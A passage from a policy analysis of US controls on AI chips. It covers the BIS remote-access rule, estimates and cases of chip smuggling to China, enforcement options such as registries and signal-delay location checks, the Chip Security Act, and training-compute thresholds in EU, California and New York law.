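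1. The seller asks the data centre for its customer checks, including whether anyone in a listed country owns or controls a customer.
2. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.
3. If listed companies will get more than 12 million TPP, the seller applies for a licence, and BIS decides case by case.
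4. If no licence is necessary, the seller ships the chips and warns the data centre that it will need one if it later starts serving such customers above the limit.

The last step extends the control beyond the first sale by requiring operators that change how they use their chips to get a licence, even if they had no part in importing them. Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to keep serving these customers.

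The *National Law Review* article converts the limit into hardware:

| Chip | TPP | Number needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

This is a low limit by the standards of leading developers. At 30 per cent of peak speed, 758 H100s would need about 2.8 years to complete a training run the size of GPT-4's. The limit is still high enough for a Chinese company that wants a few dozen chips for ordinary business.

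BIS adds up what all the listed companies receive at a site, so three Chinese customers with 300 H100s each would exceed the limit together. It also treats data centres as one site if they are linked, meaning that they share work and data over a network as a single system, so an operator can't avoid the rule by spreading a customer across several of them. But a company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators and stay below the limit at every one, and the operators might not know about the other rentals. The 7,000 chips would be awkward to combine for one large training run, and combining them might make the sites count as linked, but they could easily run copies of a finished model.

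The rule also covers middlemen. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule applies when a customer from an unrestricted country uses the chips to train models for a Chinese company, or supplies models to one. Sellers therefore have to know something about their customers' customers' customers, which seems hard to do reliably.

Systems that only recommend products or content, such as the software that picks the next video in an app, are exempt. Suppliers must report these arrangements to BIS. Alibaba and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, run large recommendation systems and also develop advanced AI models, so a data centre would have to make sure that a customer used the exempt chips only for recommendations. An exporter can't check this from an ownership register, so someone has to monitor how the chips are used.

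The rule doesn't cover chips in American data centres, because nobody has exported them. It therefore doesn't stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Texas that it can't rent in Malaysia. American authorities can supervise an operator in Texas directly, but they would need a separate rule to stop it from taking the customer.

Two other parts of the rule deal with physical chips. Most chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence regardless of use, because BIS considers diversion from these countries especially likely. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. BIS can add more countries, and Holland & Knight describes a separate requirement for the United Arab Emirates. The rule also makes it harder for chip factories to treat advanced chips designed by Chinese companies as uncontrolled.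 This should hinder Huawei from ordering chips through shell companies, as it did from TSMC.

### Chip sellers, data centres and gun dealers

The rule gives sellers and data centres a job similar to that of an American gun dealer, but with some important differences.

| | Gun dealer | Chip seller under the remote-access rule |
|---|---|---|
| Person or company to check | The buyer | The data centre, its customers and their owners |
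| Source of the answer | The FBI | Mainly the data centre itself |
| If no answer arrives | May sell after three business days | BIS presumes knowledge of a forbidden use |
| Main record | The buyer's form and the gun's serial number | The data centre's customer checks |
| After the first sale | No federal record of most private resales | A new use or a resale may need a licence |

The chip rule handles missing answers better. An ordinary ban on knowingly supplying a forbidden user gives sellers a reason not to ask awkward questions, but if a data centre's failure to answer counts as knowledge, sellers are safer asking.

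A chip seller is a weak checkpoint because it depends on information from a company that also profits from the sale. The FBI gains nothing when a gun buyer passes the check, but a data centre built for Chinese clients may lose most of its income if it reports them accurately. Ownership is also harder to establish than a criminal record, since a customer can set up a new company in Singapore within days. BIS says it wants checks to reach owners so that restructurings and spin-offs can't defeat the rule. BIS could help by running a central service that tells sellers whether a company counts as Chinese. Each seller would then have less to investigate, and an evader would have to deceive a government office instead of the least careful data centre.

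Chip sellers can afford much more thorough checks than gun dealers can. An order of 758 chips, at roughly $40,000 each, is worth about $30 million. Chip sellers are also few. BIS can severely punish a data centre that expects to keep upgrading by cutting off its supply of new chips. Mint reported that the Malaysian arm of the data-centre company Damac, which provides infrastructure to Alibaba, gave up its deposit on a $49 million land deal a day after the rule took effect. Aolani, a cloud company in Singapore whose major customer is ByteDance, wants American companies to make up at least 70 per cent of its clients by mid-2027.

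The threat works less well on an operator with only Chinese customers and no plans to buy more chips. Such a company might earn more by smuggling its chips to China than by looking for new clients, and people in the industry told Mint that they expect some smaller firms to smuggle theirs. The United States had only eight export-control officers posted abroad in 2025, though it planned to have 20 by the end of 2026.

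The new records are more useful than a gun dealer's in some ways. The monthly reports for American-owned recipients in the five countries go straight to BIS, which can add up how much computing power each recipient has received. According to the National Law Review (2026), the reports must list the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. They don't have to include serial numbers, so an inspector who finds a chip in the wrong place would have to ask the maker or seller where it came from, much as ATF does with guns.

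The formula for harm prevented gives a rough idea of what the rule might achieve. About 24 per cent of China's AI computing power passes through rented data centres. If the rule cuts off half of that, and Chinese companies replace half of what they lose, China's total falls by 0.24 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6 per cent. Only the 24 per cent is an estimate, and the other two figures are assumptions. Even perfect enforcement with no replacement would leave Chinese companies with about three-quarters of their computing power, although they would lose access to many chips faster than those they can make.

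### Whether the law covers a computing service

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS authority over exports, re-exports and transfers of items. WilmerHale notes that BIS had advised companies that selling computing capacity fell outside its rules, because the provider doesn't ship "any commodity, software, or technology to the user". BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend its authority to remote access through cloud services. That support suggests BIS didn't think it already had this authority, though it may only have wanted to remove any doubt.

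The bill had some support from both parties but had not become law by 18 November 2026. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

BIS's legal position is strongest for new shipments. These are still exports, and governments have long required export licences when the seller knows that someone will use the goods for a forbidden purpose. The position is weaker when an operator already has the chips and takes on a Chinese customer. BIS treats this change of use as a transfer within the country, although the chips haven't moved or changed hands. The position is weakest for data centres that were already serving Chinese customers and continue to do so. WilmerHale note that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition the licences for these data centres would lift.

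A court could therefore strike down part of the rule and leave the rest. If only the requirement for new shipments survived, Chinese companies could keep renting chips already in place. The control would still grow stronger within a few years, because sales are growing so fast that new chips soon provide most of the world's AI computing power.

BIS also claims much of this renting was already illegal. Its October 2023 rule required a licence for chips exported "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now says this always covered cases where a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the claims about past arrangements contestable, and they are hard to reconcile with the earlier advice.

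The claim may also make the new rule harder to administer. BIS needs data centres to disclose how much computing power they provide to Chinese companies, but an operator that does so may be admitting to three years of violations. BIS would probably get better information if it promised not to punish operators that relied on the earlier advice, provided they disclose their customers by the February deadline.

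## Finding diverted AI chips

Licences control only the sales and rentals that companies report. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a central estimate of about 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled to China by the end of 2025. That would be about a third of the country's AI computing power. The true figure could be less than half or more than twice that, because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. BIS has few inspectors abroad. But an inspector with a reliable list of the chips a data centre should have could detect that a large share were missing by checking only a handful.

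### Adding up the alleged cases

Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways, one from evidence of chips leaving lawful trade and the other from evidence of chips on sale in China. The first estimate starts with a list of alleged diversions in 2024 and 2025, drawn from indictments and investigative journalism. The alleged diversions add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases, involving the companies Supermicro and Megaspeed, make up nearly 90 per cent of that sum.

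The list needs two corrections. Some allegations may be false, or the chips may never have reached China, and other smuggling never comes to light. In simplified form:

chips smuggled = chips alleged × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers, and between none and all of the chips missing from Megaspeed, went to China. Taking the midpoint for each reduces the 282,000 to about 191,000. Epoch AI also assumes that reporting is about 80 per cent accurate, which leaves 153,000. If investigators and journalists detect a quarter of all smuggling, the total is 153,000 ÷ 0.25, or about 612,000. Epoch AI's own model repeatedly draws random values for each uncertain number instead of using midpoints. It gives a median of 530,000 and a 90 per cent interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

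The assumed detection rate makes an enormous difference:

| Share of smuggling detected | H100-equivalents smuggled | Share of China's AI computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.53 million | 56% |
| 25% | 612,000 | 34% |
| 60% | 255,000 | 18% |
| 80% | 191,000 | 14% |

The last column assumes China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from lawful imports and its own factories, because Epoch AI estimates that the alleged cases equal about a quarter of that supply.

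There is little evidence for any particular detection rate. Epoch AI's median of 25 per cent draws on studies of tax evasion (25 per cent detected) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). Its main text gives a range of 10 to 80 per cent, while a note gives 10 to 60 per cent. Epoch AI has good reason to expect a higher rate than for most smuggling, because catching a repeat offender also reveals earlier shipments. But a rate of 25 per cent implies about 459,000 undetected H100-equivalents. That could be roughly three more schemes as large as everything alleged in the Supermicro case, or hundreds of small ones.

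### Counting the sellers in China

Selling these chips is legal within China, so many sellers advertise. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors online, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. One vendor told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. Epoch AI's second estimate uses reports like these:

chips smuggled = vendors × chips sold by each ÷ share of smuggling that goes through vendors

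If 75 vendors each sold 2,000 chips in a year and handled 82 per cent of the trade, the total would be 75 × 2,000 ÷ 0.82, or about 183,000 chips. Epoch AI uses 82 per cent as its median for that share, but its range for a typical vendor's yearly sales is 204 to 12,000 chips. The resulting estimate is therefore wide, with a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents and a 90 per cent interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

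Advertised stock is a poor guide to what sellers have, since two brokers could easily advertise the same chips. CNAS (2025), a study by the think tank Center for a New American Security, found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but the researchers called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

Epoch AI averages random draws from its two estimates, giving more weight to the first because it is based on specific cases. This produces the median of 660,000 and a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Averaging narrows the interval because a low draw from one estimate often offsets a high draw from the other. That is reasonable if the two estimates have unrelated errors, but several cases appear in both, and both rely heavily on journalism, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.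 Epoch AI also calls it almost certain that the total exceeds 300,000, which is hard to reconcile with an interval that starts at 290,000.

Two earlier estimates were lower. CNAS covered 2024, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* extended its figures to 2025. The table gives medians in H100-equivalents, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets. (Medians of lopsided estimates don't add up exactly.)

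| Period | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS: 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk: 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
| Both years | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

Most of the disagreement is about which chips the smugglers moved. Epoch AI's count of chips is only 23 per cent higher than the earlier ones, but its estimate of their total computing power is 47 per cent higher, mainly because it assumes about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer and faster Blackwell models. The similar chip counts are only weak confirmation of one another, since ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed much of the CNAS method for its resale estimate.

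### Where the chips leave lawful trade

Smuggling usually begins with a legal import. A distributor or shell company in Malaysia or another third country receives the chips, relabels them and ships them to China, as the researcher Erich Grunewald explained in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Like a straw purchaser of a gun, the shell company looks like an eligible buyer when the seller checks, and it disappears after shipping the chips.

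The three main cases differ greatly in how much anyone has proved.

| Case | Alleged diversion | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| Operation Gatekeeper | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s, including attempted exports | A Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty in 2025 |
| Supermicro | $2.5 billion of servers sold to a front company | US prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 |
| Megaspeed | About 50,000 chips not found at its data centres | US officials confirmed a criminal investigation in November 2026, without announcing charges |

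Operation Gatekeeper, an American investigation into a smuggling network, has the firmest evidence but involves the fewest chips. Epoch AI counts only the 1,776 H100s that, according to the plea deal, appear to have reached China.

The defendants in the Supermicro case include a co-founder of the American server maker. Prosecutors allege that the front company couldn't store or use most of the servers it ordered and that brokers sent most of them on to China, including $510 million worth that arrived in April and May 2025. *AI Chip Smuggling* (Kozlowskyj, 2026) describes fake compliance audits, and the defendants are also accused of showing auditors dummy equipment. If so, the auditors counted machines without establishing which machines they were.

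Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia had found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The evidence of possible diversion is the gap between these counts. The rest of the chips could be in storage, in transit or in China. Megaspeed says that it complies with all laws.

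The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports following Nvidia scandal* (2026). Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list the next month. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* reports that a Malaysian subsidiary still received large shipments for another eight months. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission. If both accounts are accurate, the government was at least partly responsible for the continued shipments.

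Singapore opened its own investigation in February 2025 into possible false declarations about server purchases, according to *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026). NTV's *Nvidia CEO'su istifa etmişti. Megaspeed dosyası kamuoyuna açıldı* (2026) reports that police found too little evidence of an offence in those purchases, but that inquiries into Megaspeed and six people continue. No public record shows where the 50,000 chips are, more than two years after American officials first became suspicious.

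By November 2026 US prosecutors had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations. A Californian accused of smuggling more than $300 million of Nvidia chips faces up to 20 years in prison.

### Traces in trade and procurement records

Smuggling can show up as a mismatch between two countries' trade records, because a smuggler who lies to customs officers in Malaysia may have little reason to lie to those in China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to trade data that Epoch AI published in September 2026. The IAEA looks for the same kind of mismatch in nuclear records.

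The Supermicro servers cost about $17,700 per H100-equivalent ($2.5 billion ÷ 141,000). At that price, the $3.2 billion gap would represent about 180,000 H100-equivalents, so this one route would account for a substantial part of the estimated total. The true number could be much lower because not every server contains restricted chips, and Chinese customs may have recorded the higher prices that smugglers charge. Two customs offices can also assign the same shipment to different countries if it travels through a third port.

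To curb chip smuggling, Malaysia has since July 2025 required permits for exporting American AI chips or moving them through the country, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US senator urges help for Malaysia to curb chip smuggling* (2025). In June 2026, its customs officers stopped 72 AI servers worth $13 million at Kuala Lumpur airport, according to OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026). The exporter had declared them as computer components.

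Public documents also identify some of the people buying and moving the chips. C4ADS (2026), a report from a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, a tiny fraction of the Malaysian gap.

Chinese universities and research institutes are another visible channel. They bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and mid-January 2026, often within much larger orders, according to C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026). In one contract, a state telecommunications institute bought four A100s for a "communications management platform" from a supplier that wasn't an authorised Nvidia distributor. But a contract from 2025 doesn't show when a chip left the United States.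 The A100 was legal to export to China until October 2022, so some of these chips could have been in the country for years. The records are more useful for finding buyers and resellers to investigate than for estimating the amount of smuggling.

### Whether enforcement is cheap or merely small

BIS had about $191 million in funding in fiscal 2025 and recorded about $278 million in penalties and related recoveries, or about $1.46 for every dollar of funding. This ratio is almost useless for judging how well BIS catches chip smugglers, because BIS also licenses and polices many other goods, and one large settlement can greatly change a year's total.

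The penalties are small compared with the estimated earnings from smuggling. At the Supermicro price, the 480,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled in 2025 would have cost smugglers about $8.5 billion. Epoch AI suggests that resale prices could be 1.5 to 2 times the maker's price. Even at 1.5 times, they would have earned more than $4 billion before other costs. The $278 million in penalties would be less than 7 per cent of that, even if smugglers had paid all of it. Prison is a stronger deterrent, but only for people whom American authorities can arrest.

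BIS also has very few officers to visit buyers. Counts of those checking end use abroad in 2025 range from eight to 11. If 11 officers each made 100 visits a year (an invented figure), they would make 1,100 visits across all controlled exports. The IAEA makes nearly three times that many checks for nuclear material alone.

Enforcement is small, but expanding it could still be cheap. If an extra $50 million a year prevented a tenth of the smuggling estimated for 2025, it would keep 48,000 H100-equivalents out of China at about $1,040 each, or about $2,080 if smugglers replaced half of what they lost. Both figures are far below the price of the chips. The one-tenth is a guess, but if smugglers replaced none of their losses, preventing only 1 per cent would still cost less per H100-equivalent than the hardware.

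Paying informants could help more than hiring a few extra inspectors, because employees often know when a customer is fictitious. The Senate has passed a bill that would give whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected through their information, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill would also require BIS to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. The reward is attractive if the violator is a large server maker, but worth little if the violator is a shell company with no money left.

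### A registry and random checks

Export controls assume that officials can verify who has a chip after its sale, but Ansari points out that the rules themselves don't give them a way to do it. A registry would provide part of the answer:

1. The maker records each chip's serial number, buyer and intended site.
2. Owners report when they move, sell or scrap a chip.
3. Inspectors choose serial numbers at random and ask the owner to produce those chips.

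Inspectors don't need to count everything. If a fraction *f* of the chips is missing and an inspector checks *n* at random, the chance of discovering at least one missing chip is approximately

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips were missing, or about 37 per cent, an inspector who checked ten would find at least one missing 99 per cent of the time. If only 1 per cent were missing, the inspector would need to check about 300 for a 95 per cent chance of finding one. The size of the site hardly affects these numbers, so a few officers could catch large diversions even at very large data centres, but they would need much more time to catch small ones.

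An inspection works only if the owner can't substitute another machine. The dummy servers alleged in the Supermicro case would fool an inspector who only looked at the racks. In another case on Epoch AI's list, a broker's $120 million order was so large that Nvidia sent staff to inspect the installation. The list leaves out attempts that are known to have failed, so the inspection apparently didn't prevent the diversion. A better check would use the secret key stored in a modern AI chip, a number that lets the chip sign messages in a way that others can verify but not imitate. Inspectors would also have to visit several of an owner's sites at once, or the owner could move the same chips between them.

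The registry itself need not be expensive. If registration cost $10 a chip (another invented figure), or 0.025 per cent of a $40,000 price, registering the 5.9 million chips that Nvidia is on course to sell in 2026 would cost $59 million. Foreign governments may object more to the contents than to the cost, because the registry would show the United States where much of their computing power is. A stolen copy would also be useful to thieves or saboteurs.

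### Checking location by signal delay

A chip that can confirm its identity can also help to show where it is. In the method Grunewald describes, a trusted server at a known location sends a message to the chip, and the chip signs a reply. The server measures how long this takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply puts a limit on the distance:

maximum distance = round-trip time ÷ 2 × speed of light

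Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 km away, since the signal has to travel there and back. Shanghai is about 3,750 km from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip in Shanghai would need at least 25 milliseconds to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur. In practice it would take longer, because light travels about a third slower in optical fibre.

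A smuggler can add delay but can't remove it. Relaying the message to China through a computer in Malaysia would only make the reply slower. To fake the location, the smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key and use it to answer from Malaysia. Slow networks are more likely to cause trouble for honest owners, because they can make a chip seem further away than it is. More servers near large data centres would reduce these false alarms.

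Engineers have demonstrated the technique on Nvidia's H100, according to Transformer. Nvidia's own tool, Fleet Intelligence, combines signal delay with data from the server. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud providers that specialise in renting AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the free tool covers more than 100,000 chips. That is less than 2 per cent of the number Nvidia is on course to sell this year.

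These are mostly tests with willing owners. A smuggler would probably just disconnect the chip, which would then look the same as one that is broken or in storage. Even then, BIS can still use location checks to choose which sites to visit, which matters a great deal because it has so few officers.

Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company hasn't disclosed any penalties for owners who refuse to comply. Nvidia would be inspecting its own customers, and its chief executive said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. BIS should therefore receive the results directly instead of relying on Nvidia to report bad news about its customers.

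In August 2025 Nvidia objected to proposals for remote "kill switches", arguing that they would give hackers a way into its chips (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). That is a serious objection to a switch that could disable thousands of chips at once. A location check needs only a signed reply, though any software that communicates with the outside adds some risk. Chinese officials have also warned Nvidia against tracking features, and some lawful buyers elsewhere may prefer chips that don't report to an American company.

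### The Chip Security Act

A bill before Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require chipmakers to do more to detect diversion. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version 42–0 in March 2026. That was only a committee vote, although Kozlowskyj writes that Congress passed the bill then.

Accounts differ on whether the bill requires location checks. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which relies on a release from the bill's supporters, says it does. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* says chipmakers would have to track their chips. But ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the committee's version requires neither location tracking nor remote shut-off, and lets existing business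 practices count as security mechanisms. The Commerce Department would have a year to write rules on reporting unauthorised movements and changes of user, and could waive some of them to protect American competitiveness.

The bill had not become law as of 3 December 2026, but the Senate has put it into its version of the annual defence bill (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass at up to 65 per cent (Marketplace, *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026).

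If the committee's version becomes law, its effect will depend largely on how the Commerce Department treats chips that stop responding. A rule that only requires a report would leave BIS with a long list of unresponsive chips and few people to investigate them. The department could instead hold back the owner's next shipment until an inspector has seen the chips. Honest owners with broken equipment would sometimes have to wait, but any data centre operator that wants to keep expanding would have a strong reason to account for the chips it already has.

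## Setting a threshold for training runs

A registry with location checks could show a regulator where AI chips are, but not what they are computing. Officials can't weigh or seal a training run, so they depend on reports and indirect signs such as electricity use. The European Union, California and New York have each set a computation threshold, and developers whose models exceed it must do extra reporting and safety work. None of the three bans runs above its threshold or requires developers to get permission first.

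### Who can see a training run

The developer knows the size and purpose of a run before it starts. Everyone else sees only part of it.

| Observer | What it can see | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Planned size, data, code and test results | Very little |
| Cloud provider | Type of chip, chip-hours, network traffic, power use | Work the customer does elsewhere |
| Electricity supplier | Power drawn by the whole site | What the chips are computing |
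| Chip maker | Sales, and perhaps locations | What the chips are computing |

Cloud providers already collect most of their information for billing. Ansari reports that software has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model, from signs such as power and network use. The customers in those tests weren't trying to hide anything, and nobody has systematically tested whether a customer could disguise a training run as other work.

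Power use reveals large sites but not their purpose. Training the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. A cluster of 32,000 H100s, at roughly 700 watts each, would use about 540,000 kilowatt-hours a day for the chips alone. An electricity supplier would notice that load, but climate simulations and chatbots with millions of users can also draw a lot of power.

Ansari also describes a proposal for cloud providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. A customer could still split the work between providers. The proposal also does little about companies such as Google and Meta, which train models in their own data centres and would be reporting on themselves.

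Regulators currently rely mostly on what developers tell them. According to Ansari, the EU, the United States and Britain have no independent technical way to check the figures a developer reports or to find out whether it has left out a training run.

### What the three laws require

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
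| Includes training after the main run | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | No | Yes | Yes |
| Permission needed to train | No | No | No |

The EU presumes that a model trained above its threshold poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. The Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that these duties also cover open-source models. The Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

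The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers to estimate a model's total training compute before the main training run begins. If they expect to cross the threshold, they have two weeks to notify the Commission, so it could learn of a model months before anyone uses it. A developer can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones and shouldn't count as posing systemic risk. It can't use its safeguards to make that case, because the Commission treats them as a way of managing the risk, not as evidence that there is none.

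California's threshold covers the original run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). ZwillGen, a law firm, writes that developers with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a safety framework and update it every year, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, and protect whistleblowers.

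New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Davis Polk describes the law's threshold as identical to California's. Every developer above the threshold must publish a transparency report (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026), but companies that only use or host someone else's model are exempt. The report is due by the time the model is released, too late to affect its training.

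The original New York law defined large developers as those that had spent more than $5 million on computation for one model and $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendment replaced this with the revenue test. A well-funded start-up with no sales could therefore train an enormous model and owe only the lighter duties. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90 per cent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes. For a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2 per cent of that revenue.

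A US executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about ongoing or planned training above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The order also covered computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, which is roughly 100,000 H100s at peak speed. At 40 per cent of that speed, such a cluster could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) distinguish thresholds for the size of a run from thresholds for the capacity to carry it out in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. A capacity threshold is easier to check because inspectors can visit a cluster, though it also covers clusters that never train a model.

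### From chips to FLOP

The EU guidelines offer a simple way to estimate a run:

FLOP = number of chips × seconds × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved

An H100 running at about 40 per cent of its peak speed does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second. (Sastry and colleagues' 30 per cent is more cautious.) To reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, a developer would need

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 90 × 86,400) ≈ 32,000 chips.

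The EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is much easier to reach. In a year, 750 H100s would perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just short of it. These chips would cost about $30 million and fall just under the 12 million TPP limit in the American remote-access rule. A medium-sized company could afford them if it was willing to wait a year for its model.

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, assume a rental price of $1.80 per chip-hour, which they call rather optimistic. At that price, the run would cost about $125 million. They estimate $70 million, which would require the chips to reach about 70 per cent of the peak speed used here.

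The guidelines also allow an estimate based on the model itself. For many language models, the total number of operations is about six times the number of parameters (learned numbers, such as weights) times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would therefore use about 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

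A regulator could compare the compute a developer reports with an estimate based on chip-hours, much as nuclear inspectors compare records with measurements. If a developer reported 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP but its cloud bills showed 10 million chip-hours, the hardware could have performed about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The regulator could then ask whether wasted time or failed experiments explained the difference.

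The Commission accepts an error of up to 30 per cent in estimates of training compute, so a model reported at 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold. Developers near the threshold have a reason to choose the lower of two defensible estimates.

The Commission also had to decide which computation counts toward the threshold. If a developer generates 100 examples and trains on the best ten, it must include the computation for all 100, unless the data are public. It can leave out computation used for safety tests, or for experiments that only taught its staff something. Every operation counts equally, whether it uses 4-bit or 16-bit numbers. The export rules give less weight to operations on shorter numbers, so the EU total can't be calculated from a chip's TPP.

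A company that modifies someone else's model usually becomes responsible for it only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that means more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Much smaller modifications can still change what a model will do, for example by removing its refusals to answer dangerous questions.

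### How fast a threshold decays

The table shows how quickly better training methods could reduce the compute needed to reproduce a model that originally took 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The figures in brackets are the number of H100s needed for a 90-day run.

| Years later | If efficiency triples each year | If it rises sixfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ (32,000) | 10²⁶ (32,000) |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ (10,700) | 1.7 × 10²⁵ (5,400) |
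| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ (3,600) | 2.8 × 10²⁴ (890) |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ (1,200) | 4.6 × 10²³ (150) |

The compute needed to match a model that only just crossed California's threshold would fall below the EU's threshold in about 25 months at the slower rate, or 15 months at the faster one. If the Commission needed two years to notice a dangerous capability and change the threshold, developers could already be reaching that capability below it. Drug regulators face the same lag when they list a new precursor.

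A threefold yearly gain is close to Epoch AI's estimate for language models built between 2012 and 2023. Ball's 2025 forecast of a tenfold yearly fall concerns the cost of a capability, which also falls when chips get cheaper. The computation a dollar buys grows about 1.4-fold a year, and dividing ten by 1.4 leaves a gain of about sevenfold. Even that may not be comparable with the threefold figure, because the price of using a model can fall for reasons unrelated to training, such as competition.

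Estimates also depend on what researchers hold constant. Studies of how well models predict text measure improvements in the main training run, while studies of test scores also capture gains from later training and better use of the finished model. Some new methods may save a lot of computation in very large runs but little in small ones. And if a small model learned from a larger one, its low training total can look like an improvement in efficiency because it leaves out the computation used to train the larger model. A regulator worried about small groups should therefore want to know how quickly small models are improving without learning from larger ones.

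The threshold also covers more models as developers spend more on training. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10²⁶. A fixed threshold can therefore produce too many reports for officials to read while still missing newly dangerous models that fall below it.

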